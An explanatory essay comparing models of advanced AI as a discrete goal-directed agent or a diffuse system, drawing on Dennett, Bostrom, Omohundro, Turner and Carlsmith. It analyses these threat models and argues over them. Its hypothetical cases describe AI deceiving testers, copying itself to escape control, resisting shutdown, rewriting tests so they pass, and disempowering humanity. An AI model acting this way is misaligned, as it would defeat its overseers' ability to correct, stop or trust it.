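# Whether advanced AI is better modelled as a discrete agent or as a diffuse system

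## The question and the terms it needs

Arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) depend on assumptions about what form advanced AI would take. On the discrete-agent model, it would be one or a few bounded systems with their own goals, and the danger is that they turn against people. On the diffuse-system model, it would be many interacting parts spread through companies, governments and homes, with no single centre, so there might be no adversary to defeat. The choice of model affects what researchers test for, what regulators license and what anyone could do in an emergency.

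In a simple version of the discrete-agent story, a company trains a system to do research and accidentally gives it a goal the company would reject. The system predicts that its developers would retrain it if they found out, so it gives the expected answers during testing, copies itself to a server outside their control, and gathers money and computing power until nobody can stop it. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "Property X" for the traits this story needs: agent-like behaviour, long-range planning, and strategic awareness, meaning an understanding of the world in terms of power and influence. The paper ties these traits to instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Property X comes in degrees. The paper rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes,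 at none or low, and the ChatGPT of that time at low to medium, because it showed neither agency nor strategic planning.

An emergency might look different under the diffuse-system model. Hospitals, banks, grid operators and software firms all use AI from several suppliers, and one firm's system feeds its output into another's. The systems' combined activity starts to do serious damage. A government orders one supplier to switch off its model, but customers move to a competitor within a day. Engineers search the components and find no hidden plan in any of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that stopping one running copy stops the wider activity only if the other components depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability,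 may first appear as a "patchwork" of cooperating agents, with its generality coming mainly from their cooperation.

### What "the AI" can refer to

Training a model produces its weights, a file of many billions of numbers. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips and runs it, and the same file can run many times. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task and its own context. The context consists of the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any stored memories and descriptions of tools. Two instances with identical weights can behave quite differently because their contexts differ.

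Surrounding software lets the model act by passing its requests to tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and returning the results. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes the usual cycle as observation, reasoning and action, repeated until the task is complete. The software can also start more instances of the model. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) describes one arrangement, in which an orchestrator assigns tasks to worker agents. In other arrangements, each agent passes its work to the next, or agents debate as peers with no permanent controller.

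All of this software runs in data centres, but its boundaries do not match those of the hardware. A single conversation may use a shifting set of chips in data centres on more than one continent. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so no company can switch off every copy.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an invented case, set in 2030, in which a user lets Anthropic's Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on GPT-7, a cluster of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with the group. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude build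 that approved one of the connections. The number of AI actors in this case depends on how they are counted. Counting by instance gives eighteen Claudes, counting by weights gives one, and counting by concerted action might include the GPT and Qwen systems in the same actor.

Agents are harder to count over time, because an agent can receive new weights, then a revised system prompt, then a fresh conversation, until nothing of the original remains. A copy may keep only the weights, or the whole conversation too. Behaviour is an uncertain guide to whether two instances are the same agent, since they can act alike while pursuing different goals. Existing law does not resolve these difficulties. Arbel and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess whether a model might evade their control, but does not specify how to attribute the evasion when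 the model runs as millions of instances and starts subagents.

### Three questions inside the word "diffuse"

People who call advanced AI diffuse may mean that it runs in many places, that it contains many decision-makers, or that nobody and nothing in it aims at the outcome. These claims are separate but easy to confuse.

The physical location of an AI's hardware is little help in deciding whether to model it as a discrete agent or a diffuse system. A large email service runs on many thousands of machines, and the company that owns it can still switch it off. Similarly, one AI agent could run on ten thousand machines and have a single plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that a distributed network is not necessarily beyond control, because isolation boundaries, monitoring and shutdown procedures can preserve the ability to intervene. Those measures have to cover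 the whole process, including anything that would keep running after a few components stop.

There can be many decision-makers even when all the hardware is in one building. Suppose rival firms rent racks in the same data centre and run their negotiating agents there. Cutting power to the building would stop all the agents, but they have no common plan, and each may be trying to outdo the others.

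A further question is whether anyone aims at the outcome. Matteucci and colleagues use a common division of AI harms into accidents, misuse and structural harms. In an accident the system does not work as intended, and in misuse an operator sets out to hurt someone. In a structural harm the system works as intended and the operator means no harm, but the system's interaction with the world still causes harm, for instance by adding to unemployment. Because this division classifies harms by the operator's intentions, the harm from an AI that deceived its developers to seize resources would count as an accident, even though the AI itself was aiming at the result. For the dispute between the two models, an aim counts whether it belongs to a person or to a machine.

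The invented cases below show the three answers varying independently.

| Case | Where it runs | Decision-makers | Does anyone or anything aim at the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planning system on ten thousand machines in several countries deceives its operator to avoid retraining | Many places | One | Yes, the system |
| Rival firms' trading agents set off a market crash | One building | Many | No |
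| A criminal sends thousands of agents, built on different models, against hospitals | Many places | Many, under one person's direction | Yes, the criminal |
| A maintenance agent deletes a database that it has mistaken for a spare copy | One machine | One | No |

In its strongest form, the diffuse-system model describes advanced AI as spread across many places, with many decision-makers and no aim. The discrete-agent model requires few decision-makers and an aim, but allows any number of locations. So finding that an AI model runs in forty countries is not evidence against a single adversary. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) also classifies AI agency along three dimensions. A series of security incidents prompted the paper, which notes that nobody had attributed the systems' unauthorised actions to any particular agent, whether the company as a whole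 or the developers who set up the tests.

### Agents and the intentional stance

To count decision-makers, we need a test for what qualifies as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one based on prediction in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the material and assumes the system will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

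An AI agent might be told to repair a program until the program passes a set of tests. Predicting what the agent will do by tracing the currents through its chips would be hopeless. From the design stance, we would predict that it will try to repair the program, since its developers trained it to follow instructions. If we take the intentional stance, we suppose that the agent wants the tests to pass and believes that it can edit the test file. We can then foresee that it may rewrite the tests, which the design stance would lead us to miss.

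Dennett answers the objection that this test lets in everything by requiring the stance to add predictive power. A lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but it does not qualify, because everyone already knew it would stay put. A chess computer does qualify, because asking which move would serve its purposes is far easier than computing its electrical states. A thermostat is near the bottom of the range. One can say that it wants the room at a certain temperature, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank, so its "belief" about the room has very little content.

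To take Dennett's intentional stance toward something is to predict its behaviour by supposing that it chooses actions to reach goals. Anyone can take the stance toward anything, but on Dennett's account, whether it predicts well is an objective matter. An agent, in this sense, is a system whose behaviour the stance predicts well. Such a system need not be conscious, and Arbel and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they treat AI systems as agents for legal purposes.

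The definition is not limited to single bodies or single instances. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that people say a country wants something or a company has a new strategy, and develops a formal account of when such talk is justified. Dennett also allowed that one pattern in a system's behaviour does not exclude another. A thousand instances might each be an agent with a small task and together be one agent with a large one, just as soldiers have their own purposes within an army that has an objective. It may then be correct to describe the same system as many agents at one level and as one agent at another.

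### Singletons and collective superintelligence

Both pictures are older than the current generation of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave each a term. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, meaning one far beyond human intelligence, would be a singleton, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

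A singleton, a world with one agency at the top, resembles the discrete-agent model on the largest scale, but Bostrom's definition also covers looser arrangements. A singleton "need not be monolithic", he wrote, and could contain many different independent agents with their own goals. It could arise without a conqueror, if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values or if one self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only to enforce certain background conditions. A singleton could therefore look thoroughly diffuse to its inhabitants.

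The companion term, collective superintelligence, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces the book's definition, which is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across a wide range of very general fields. The book also describes speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, collectives do best at tasks that divide into parts, and they improve with more members or better organisation.

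Corporations are the closest existing thing to a collective superintelligence. *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group, and companies are also slow. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the chain responds no faster than the employee at the door, and any extra intelligence the organisation contributes went into procedures it settled months earlier. AI collectives might avoid some of this slowness. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that their members will communicate at very high bandwidth, and describes a collective of copies of one base agent as the extreme case.

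"Singleton" describes who has the final say, and "collective superintelligence" describes where the ability comes from, so neither term decides between the agent model and the system model. A million copies of one model, all serving one goal and strong enough to overrule everyone else, would be both a singleton and a collective superintelligence. If the million agents competed instead, they could still be collectively superintelligent with nobody in charge.

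### What makes one model better than another

A model in this dispute is a simplified description that people use for a purpose, and it is better than its rival if it predicts behaviour, identifies threats or guides action more accurately. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrated this with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while sending the rule takes far fewer. If stray dots spoil the picture, the sender can add a list of exceptions, though with enough exceptions the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list.

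More than one pattern can pass that test. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in the same series. Jones uses a simple rule and budgets for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a complicated rule that fails perhaps 5 per cent of the time. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer, because quick calculations leave time for more bets. The choice between the rules depends on how easy each is to apply and how dangerous its errors are. Dennett also borrowed an example from biology, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. An investigator who wants to know which instance broke into a network needs to track individuals, as the bird does, but an official who wants to know what ten million agents are doing to the labour market can average over them, as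 the anteater does.

A model of how AI systems behave can be right on almost every day and still be a poor guide to catastrophic threats if it is wrong on the one day when some of them coordinate against their operators. Officials who make the opposite mistake, and watch only for an AI that plots against people, may miss harm that builds up from thousands of lawful transactions.

We need to count agents correctly if the count is to guide action. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. The authorities punish Anna whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishments do not deter Betty, and the authorities need to treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did and leave Betty free to carry on. Deterrence then works only if the authorities treat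 the twins as one agent.

The same reasoning leads to testable predictions about AI. Suppose an operator shuts down a misbehaving instance. If the remaining instances share its goal, they would likely try to replace it or conceal what it did. If each has only its own task, they would likely continue as before. If customer demand drives the activity, another company's model would likely soon be doing the same work, even though no instance acted to bring this about.

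## The case for modelling advanced AI as a goal-directed agent

People who model advanced AI as an agent expect it to resist correction, and they see this as the main difference between AI and other dangerous technologies. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI agent with a goal that people oppose would try to spread, and it might plan better than the people who want to stop it.

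The argument begins with the claim that developers will build AI systems that pursue goals, some of which will differ from what people want. Instrumental convergence implies that those systems would have reason to resist shutdown and seek power.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). In a talk about the paper in March 2008, he applied it to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Its designers gave it no malice, but it can't play chess while it is switched off. A shutdown is therefore one of the worst outcomes by the standard of its goal, and the robot has reason to prevent it. It also has reason to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and take resources, because all of this would help it play chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he compares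 the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro thought such a robot would also try to improve itself. A better algorithm would improve the robot's play in every later game, so a capable robot would look for ways to rewrite its own software. Rewriting is risky because a small mistake could change the goal. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. A self-improving agent would therefore try to work out exactly what its goal is and guard it against changes. Omohundro doubted that engineers could prevent self-improvement by locking the agent out of its own code, because the agent would look for a way around the lock, perhaps by building a second agent to do the forbidden work.

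He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Careful design could therefore prevent them in principle. The engineer Eric Drexler, a leading proponent of the rival picture, denies that AI systems would acquire such drives simply by becoming more capable.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

The chess robot starts out with a clear goal, but real AI systems might not. Omohundro expects them to end up with one, and his argument comes from economics. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. According to Omohundro, the theorems behind this idea show that any agent that behaves otherwise can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.

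Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could travel round the three cities forever, gladly paying each fare and never ending up better off. Competitors have a motive to find and exploit inconsistent preferences like these. A self-improving AI would also look for weaknesses in itself that nobody had exploited yet. If it removed them all, an AI that began with conflicting tendencies would end up with one consistent set of goals, much as the discrete-agent model supposes.

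An AI might not bother to remove its inconsistencies. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities loses little if it refuses to bet or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that the agent could spend on its goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can be safe from exploitation without maximising any utility function. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Tokyo, and a slightly higher salary in either city would not change that. A trader might try to move it from Paris to Tokyo, and then back to Paris on a lower salary. The agent can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. No utility function can represent this agent's preferences,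 because they leave some pairs of options unranked.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that the theorems' conditions are also too easy to meet. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks twitching highest. Calling it a utility maximiser doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour, so by Dennett's test it is no more an agent than the lectern described as wanting to stay where it is.

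These objections count strongly against the claim that rationality alone will make any system pursue goals, but less against arguments that start from systems that already have goals. Carlsmith avoids relying on utility maximisation and assumes only that a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Developers may build such systems because customers want them. Without the theorems, however, there is no general reason to expect a system's goals to stay consistent from one situation to the next, and only experiments can show how consistent they are.

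### How a capable system could have the wrong goal

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill even if it wanted only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If he is right, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out what is right and do it.

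Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom granted that some moral facts might motivate any fully rational being, but argued that a system could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them.

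The orthogonality thesis is only a claim that such minds are possible. An argument that developers are likely to produce one also needs a claim about training, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticise the book, call it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central prediction is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

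The economist Robin Hanson, another critic, paraphrased the book's starting point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He wrote that knowing that natural selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what that mind will want in other circumstances. For example, a liking for sweetness led our ancestors to high-calorie food, but people now pay extra for sweeteners because they contain almost no calories. Someone who knew only that evolution rewards eating enough would have been unlikely to predict diet cola. Similarly, an AI that behaves helpfully throughout training might turn out to want something else once it has more options.

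*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out the remaining steps of an argument of this type, without endorsing it. Almost anything in the environment is a potential resource, so an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take the environment apart. People need that environment to live, and they would object long before it became uninhabitable, which gives the AI a reason to act against them first, even if it doesn't hate them. Restrictions would fail against a sufficiently powerful agent because there are so many ways round them.

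Small experiments described in Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, confirm that training can produce unintended goals. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head.

Thorstad, a critic of the argument, replies that these were very simple systems. A language model has been trained on text about nearly every area of human life and can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

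GPT-4o's answer shows that the model can identify what people value. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a system with a hidden goal would also have reason to give the reassuring answer. Thorstad grants that a system intent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce it. Carlsmith worries that developers select systems by their measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Still, none of the experiments Thorstad reviews shows an unintended goal on a catastrophic scale.

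### The means that most goals share

We usually predict what agents will do from what they want, which is difficult if we don't know what an AI wants. Bostrom offered the instrumental convergence thesis as a way to predict some of what a capable agent will do without knowing its final goal. He discussed five means that are useful for many different final goals: staying in existence, keeping its final goal unchanged, improving its own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

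Bostrom attached conditions to each of these instrumental goals. Staying in existence is useful only if the agent's goal extends into the future. Better thinking is useful only if its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. For a sea squirt larva, they no longer do once it has fixed itself permanently to a suitable rock, and it digests part of its own brain. An agent might deliberately change its final goal, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. And an agent that arrives late may find that its rivals already hold all the resources within reach.

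Carlsmith gives the example of a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI ran in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team gained anything directly from handling the objects. The hiders learned to use the blocks to barricade themselves in a room, and the seekers learned to get over the barricade with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room. Controlling the ramp helped them hide, and training produced this behaviour without anyone specifying it. Carlsmith adds that it is unclear how much planning the players did, and that the researchers seem to have designed the game to see whether tool use would emerge.

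### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this reasoning mathematically, using Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

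In a simple example, an agent has two possible moves. One leads to shutdown, a single end state. The other leads to a hub, where the agent can choose between three end states, A, B and C. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and only that state's reward matters. The four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, so each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best one time in four, so the optimal policy goes to the hub three times in four.

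We can check this by counting. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on shutdown, and the other eighteen put it on A, B or C. If the hub led to a thousand end states instead of three, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments. This result doesn't depend on the agent fearing shutdown or enjoying power.

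Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state s by averaging over possible rewards:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets for already being in s, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

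The general theorem applies to any set of rewards, even if they aren't drawn independently. It covers every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Suppose two moves lead to separate parts of the world, and the options in one part include a relabelled copy of all the options in the other. Then at least as many shuffles favour the part with more options as favour the part with fewer. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost gets one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

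Seeking power is not always optimal, even in these simple worlds. Turner and colleagues describe one in which a northern route leads to three lasting outcomes, while a north-eastern route leads to only two of them but reaches those two sooner. The northern route gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because an agent that wants either of the outcomes available on both routes does better by going north-east.

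#### From optimal policies to trained networks

Turner and colleagues cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The theorem is about optimal policies, but the policies networks learn in training are rarely optimal. It also gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers try to choose good rewards.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which means that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown has three counterparts that lead elsewhere, then at least three times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that AI systems will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people want general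 systems that they can direct at many tasks.

But their condition is so weak that a program picking end states at random also meets it. In the example with the hub, such a program would avoid shutdown three times in four despite having no goal. A result that covers such a wide range of systems gives less support to modelling advanced AI as a goal-directed agent. Turner and Tadepalli also note that reward may not describe a trained network's goal. Reward adjusts the network during training, and nothing guarantees that the finished network will pursue reward in new situations.

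Thorstad mainly objects to counting states. He imagines engineers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten end states in the example above, the optimal policy would go there ten times in thirteen. So either engineers can solve the shutdown problem by adding more states to Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that those states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

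He gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, but could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list greatly increases the share of possible value systems that favour crime, but it hardly changes the chance that a normally raised person will commit one. That chance depends on how the person acquired their values. An AI acquires its values through training, which Turner and colleagues' model leaves out. They acknowledge that developers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

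I think the theorem is valuable because it shows exactly why survival and keeping options open are useful for most goals, but it gives no information about which goals training will produce.

More elaborate models might not settle the matter either. According to Kovarik and colleagues, a model could test the argument for extinction only if it included a world that the agent can take apart, an outcome that represents human extinction, and some way round restrictions, such as making copies. Each addition makes the mathematics harder, and they suggest that the danger, if real, could be "invisible to current scientific methods".

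### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the argument into premises and gave each a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He called them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

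| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
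| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He had always described the numbers as unstable, and his low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Treating the first premise as certain and keeping his other original numbers gives about 8 per cent.

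Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also mislead. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower estimate. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though by then he was used to his earlier answer. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by a dangerous system that someone built out of curiosity, despite having little incentive to do so.

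Carlsmith's estimates in the table include a concession to the diffuse-system model. He gave a 20 per cent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build APS systems, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out to be less useful than they seem. Collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, without adding up to an agent. His argument also doesn't require a single AI to take over the world, since the trillion dollars of damage and the final disempowerment are totals to which many separate systems could contribute. It does require those systems to plan, and to seek power because of their own objectives.

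### How much power, and for how long

An agent may find power useful and still not seize it. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe works only if AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

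Carlsmith had considered a similar objection, that most people aren't especially hungry for power. He replied that their restraint depends heavily on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and will probably fail. But most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI far more capable than its overseers might find many kinds of power that easy to get.

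This reply accounts for people who hold back because power is hard to gain, but not for Thorstad, who holds back because he thinks robbery is wrong. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training can give an AI scruples that still hold when breaking them would be easy and to the AI's advantage.

Carlsmith thought that an AI might have flawed goals without seeking power. He described an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only town A during certain storms, when it should also supply town B. That could do a lot of harm, but the AI isn't hacking into extra computers or resisting its operators. Training might produce systems like this that never consider seizing power, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they can see. Carlsmith was still uneasy about relying on this, because the system would understand that power would help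 and would be planning in pursuit of its flawed goal, yet would have to skip over plans to seek power every time.

Another way to limit the danger would be to give AI systems modest goals. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent doesn't mind using resources and has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. An agent that prefers to use fewer resources, or that is satisfied once it is 99 per cent sure, would stop after a few checks.

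Short-lived goals weaken the argument more directly. An agent that cares only about finishing a task in the next hour has reason to avoid being shut down during that hour, but no reason to plan for next year. Carlsmith accepts that limited time horizons could reduce the damage, and that an AI would have reason to deceive its testers only if it cared about what happens after its release. But businesses want AI that can manage long projects, so developers have an incentive to build systems with longer horizons. An agent with a one-hour goal could also do serious damage within that hour, though it would be less likely to spend months hiding its intentions.

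### Why an agent would make copies of itself

One agent can run on many machines, and proponents of the agent model expect a capable agent to spread itself on purpose. Omohundro's chess robot copies itself to other machines, and Carlsmith lists backup copies among his examples of power-seeking. A copy can keep pursuing the goal if someone shuts down the original. More copies can also do more work, and Carlsmith expects them to share information and coordinate much better than groups of people do.

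Bostrom explained why a software agent might not care which copy survives. People usually value their own survival for its own sake, but an AI may value it only as a means to its goal. If an exact duplicate will pursue the same goal, losing the original matters little. He imagined populations of AI agents that swap memories, download skills and rewrite their personalities, until they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate individuals. Final goals might then be a better way to tell agents apart than bodies or memories.

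Copying also helps an agent get round rules. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a restriction on one agent may not cover its copies or the successors it builds. A court order to stop using a certain program would have little effect if the program had already written another to do the same work.

The agent model therefore predicts physical spread. Finding it wouldn't confirm the model, though, because companies already run huge numbers of copies to serve paying customers. Copies that an AI made without permission would be better evidence, especially if it made them just before a planned shutdown and they kept pursuing the same goal.

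The prediction also depends on the copies continuing to share that goal. A copy of the weights alone might pursue a different one. To make reliable copies, an agent would have to reproduce whatever holds its goal and keep the copies' goals from diverging as they took on different tasks. If it couldn't, it would have less reason to copy itself, since each copy might compete with it for resources.

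## The case for modelling advanced AI as a diffuse and ubiquitous system

A capable agent might copy itself across the world, but AI could also end up everywhere simply because people keep installing it. Proponents of the diffuse-system model expect AI to spread in this ordinary way, and they doubt that the result would be an agent. Their case can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI runs as many parts, and people can replace any part without stopping the rest.
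2. Those parts do some of the work in most human activities.
3. The means to rebuild the system, such as published methods, chips and model weights, are in many hands.
4. People come to depend on the system, so they have strong reasons to keep it running.
5. Therefore there is no bounded thing that anyone could fight or unplug.

Electricity is already a diffuse and ubiquitous system. An engineer can close a power station, but other stations take up the load. Nearly every building has wiring, many firms know how to make a generator, and no hospital would agree to go without electricity. A government that wanted to get rid of it would fail, even though it would have no enemy to defeat.

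This version of the argument combines the work of writers who disagree about how much to worry about AI. Drexler supplies most of the case for the first premise. Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed the "patchwork" hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*, support the first two. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), expect AI to reach most of the economy, as electricity did, but over decades.

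The other premises get less attention. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, briefly supports the premise about rebuilding. He writes that bats could never borrow the wings that birds evolved, whereas one AI team's improvement soon reaches the others through publications and open-source releases. He also comes closest to the premise about dependence when he warns that AI might become so good at giving people what they appear to want that it damages their judgement and abilities. But he doesn't argue that people would become unable to switch it off.

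| Authors | What they take advanced AI to be | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | A pool of services that people combine as they need them | Mostly reassuring: people can steer it, though it could harm them by pleasing them |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A network of agents with different skills | Alarming: it could reach general ability before anyone notices |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet | Reassuring about an AI takeover, but worried about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power |

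Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the conclusion as stated, because they think people can keep control. The frightening version, in which AI is everywhere and nobody can remove it, depends mainly on the premises about rebuilding and dependence, which the three argue for least.

### Intelligence as a service

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of superintelligence had treated AI as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that came from an idealised model of human decision-makers. He suggested starting from what engineers were building, which was software that performed tasks for people. He called the endpoint of this trend Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of services that could together do almost any task at a superhuman level.

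Translation was one of his examples of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. An excellent translation program would need to know a lot about the world, including law, cooking and insults. It could use all that knowledge to translate a contract into Portuguese and have no further aim once it finished. On this view, a system's aims can be limited without limiting its knowledge.

The collection of AI services becomes general because it includes services that develop new ones. Suppose a museum needs software to read water-damaged parish registers, and none exists. Development services would gather examples, then train and test a model. On this view, an agent is just one kind of product that the services can supply.

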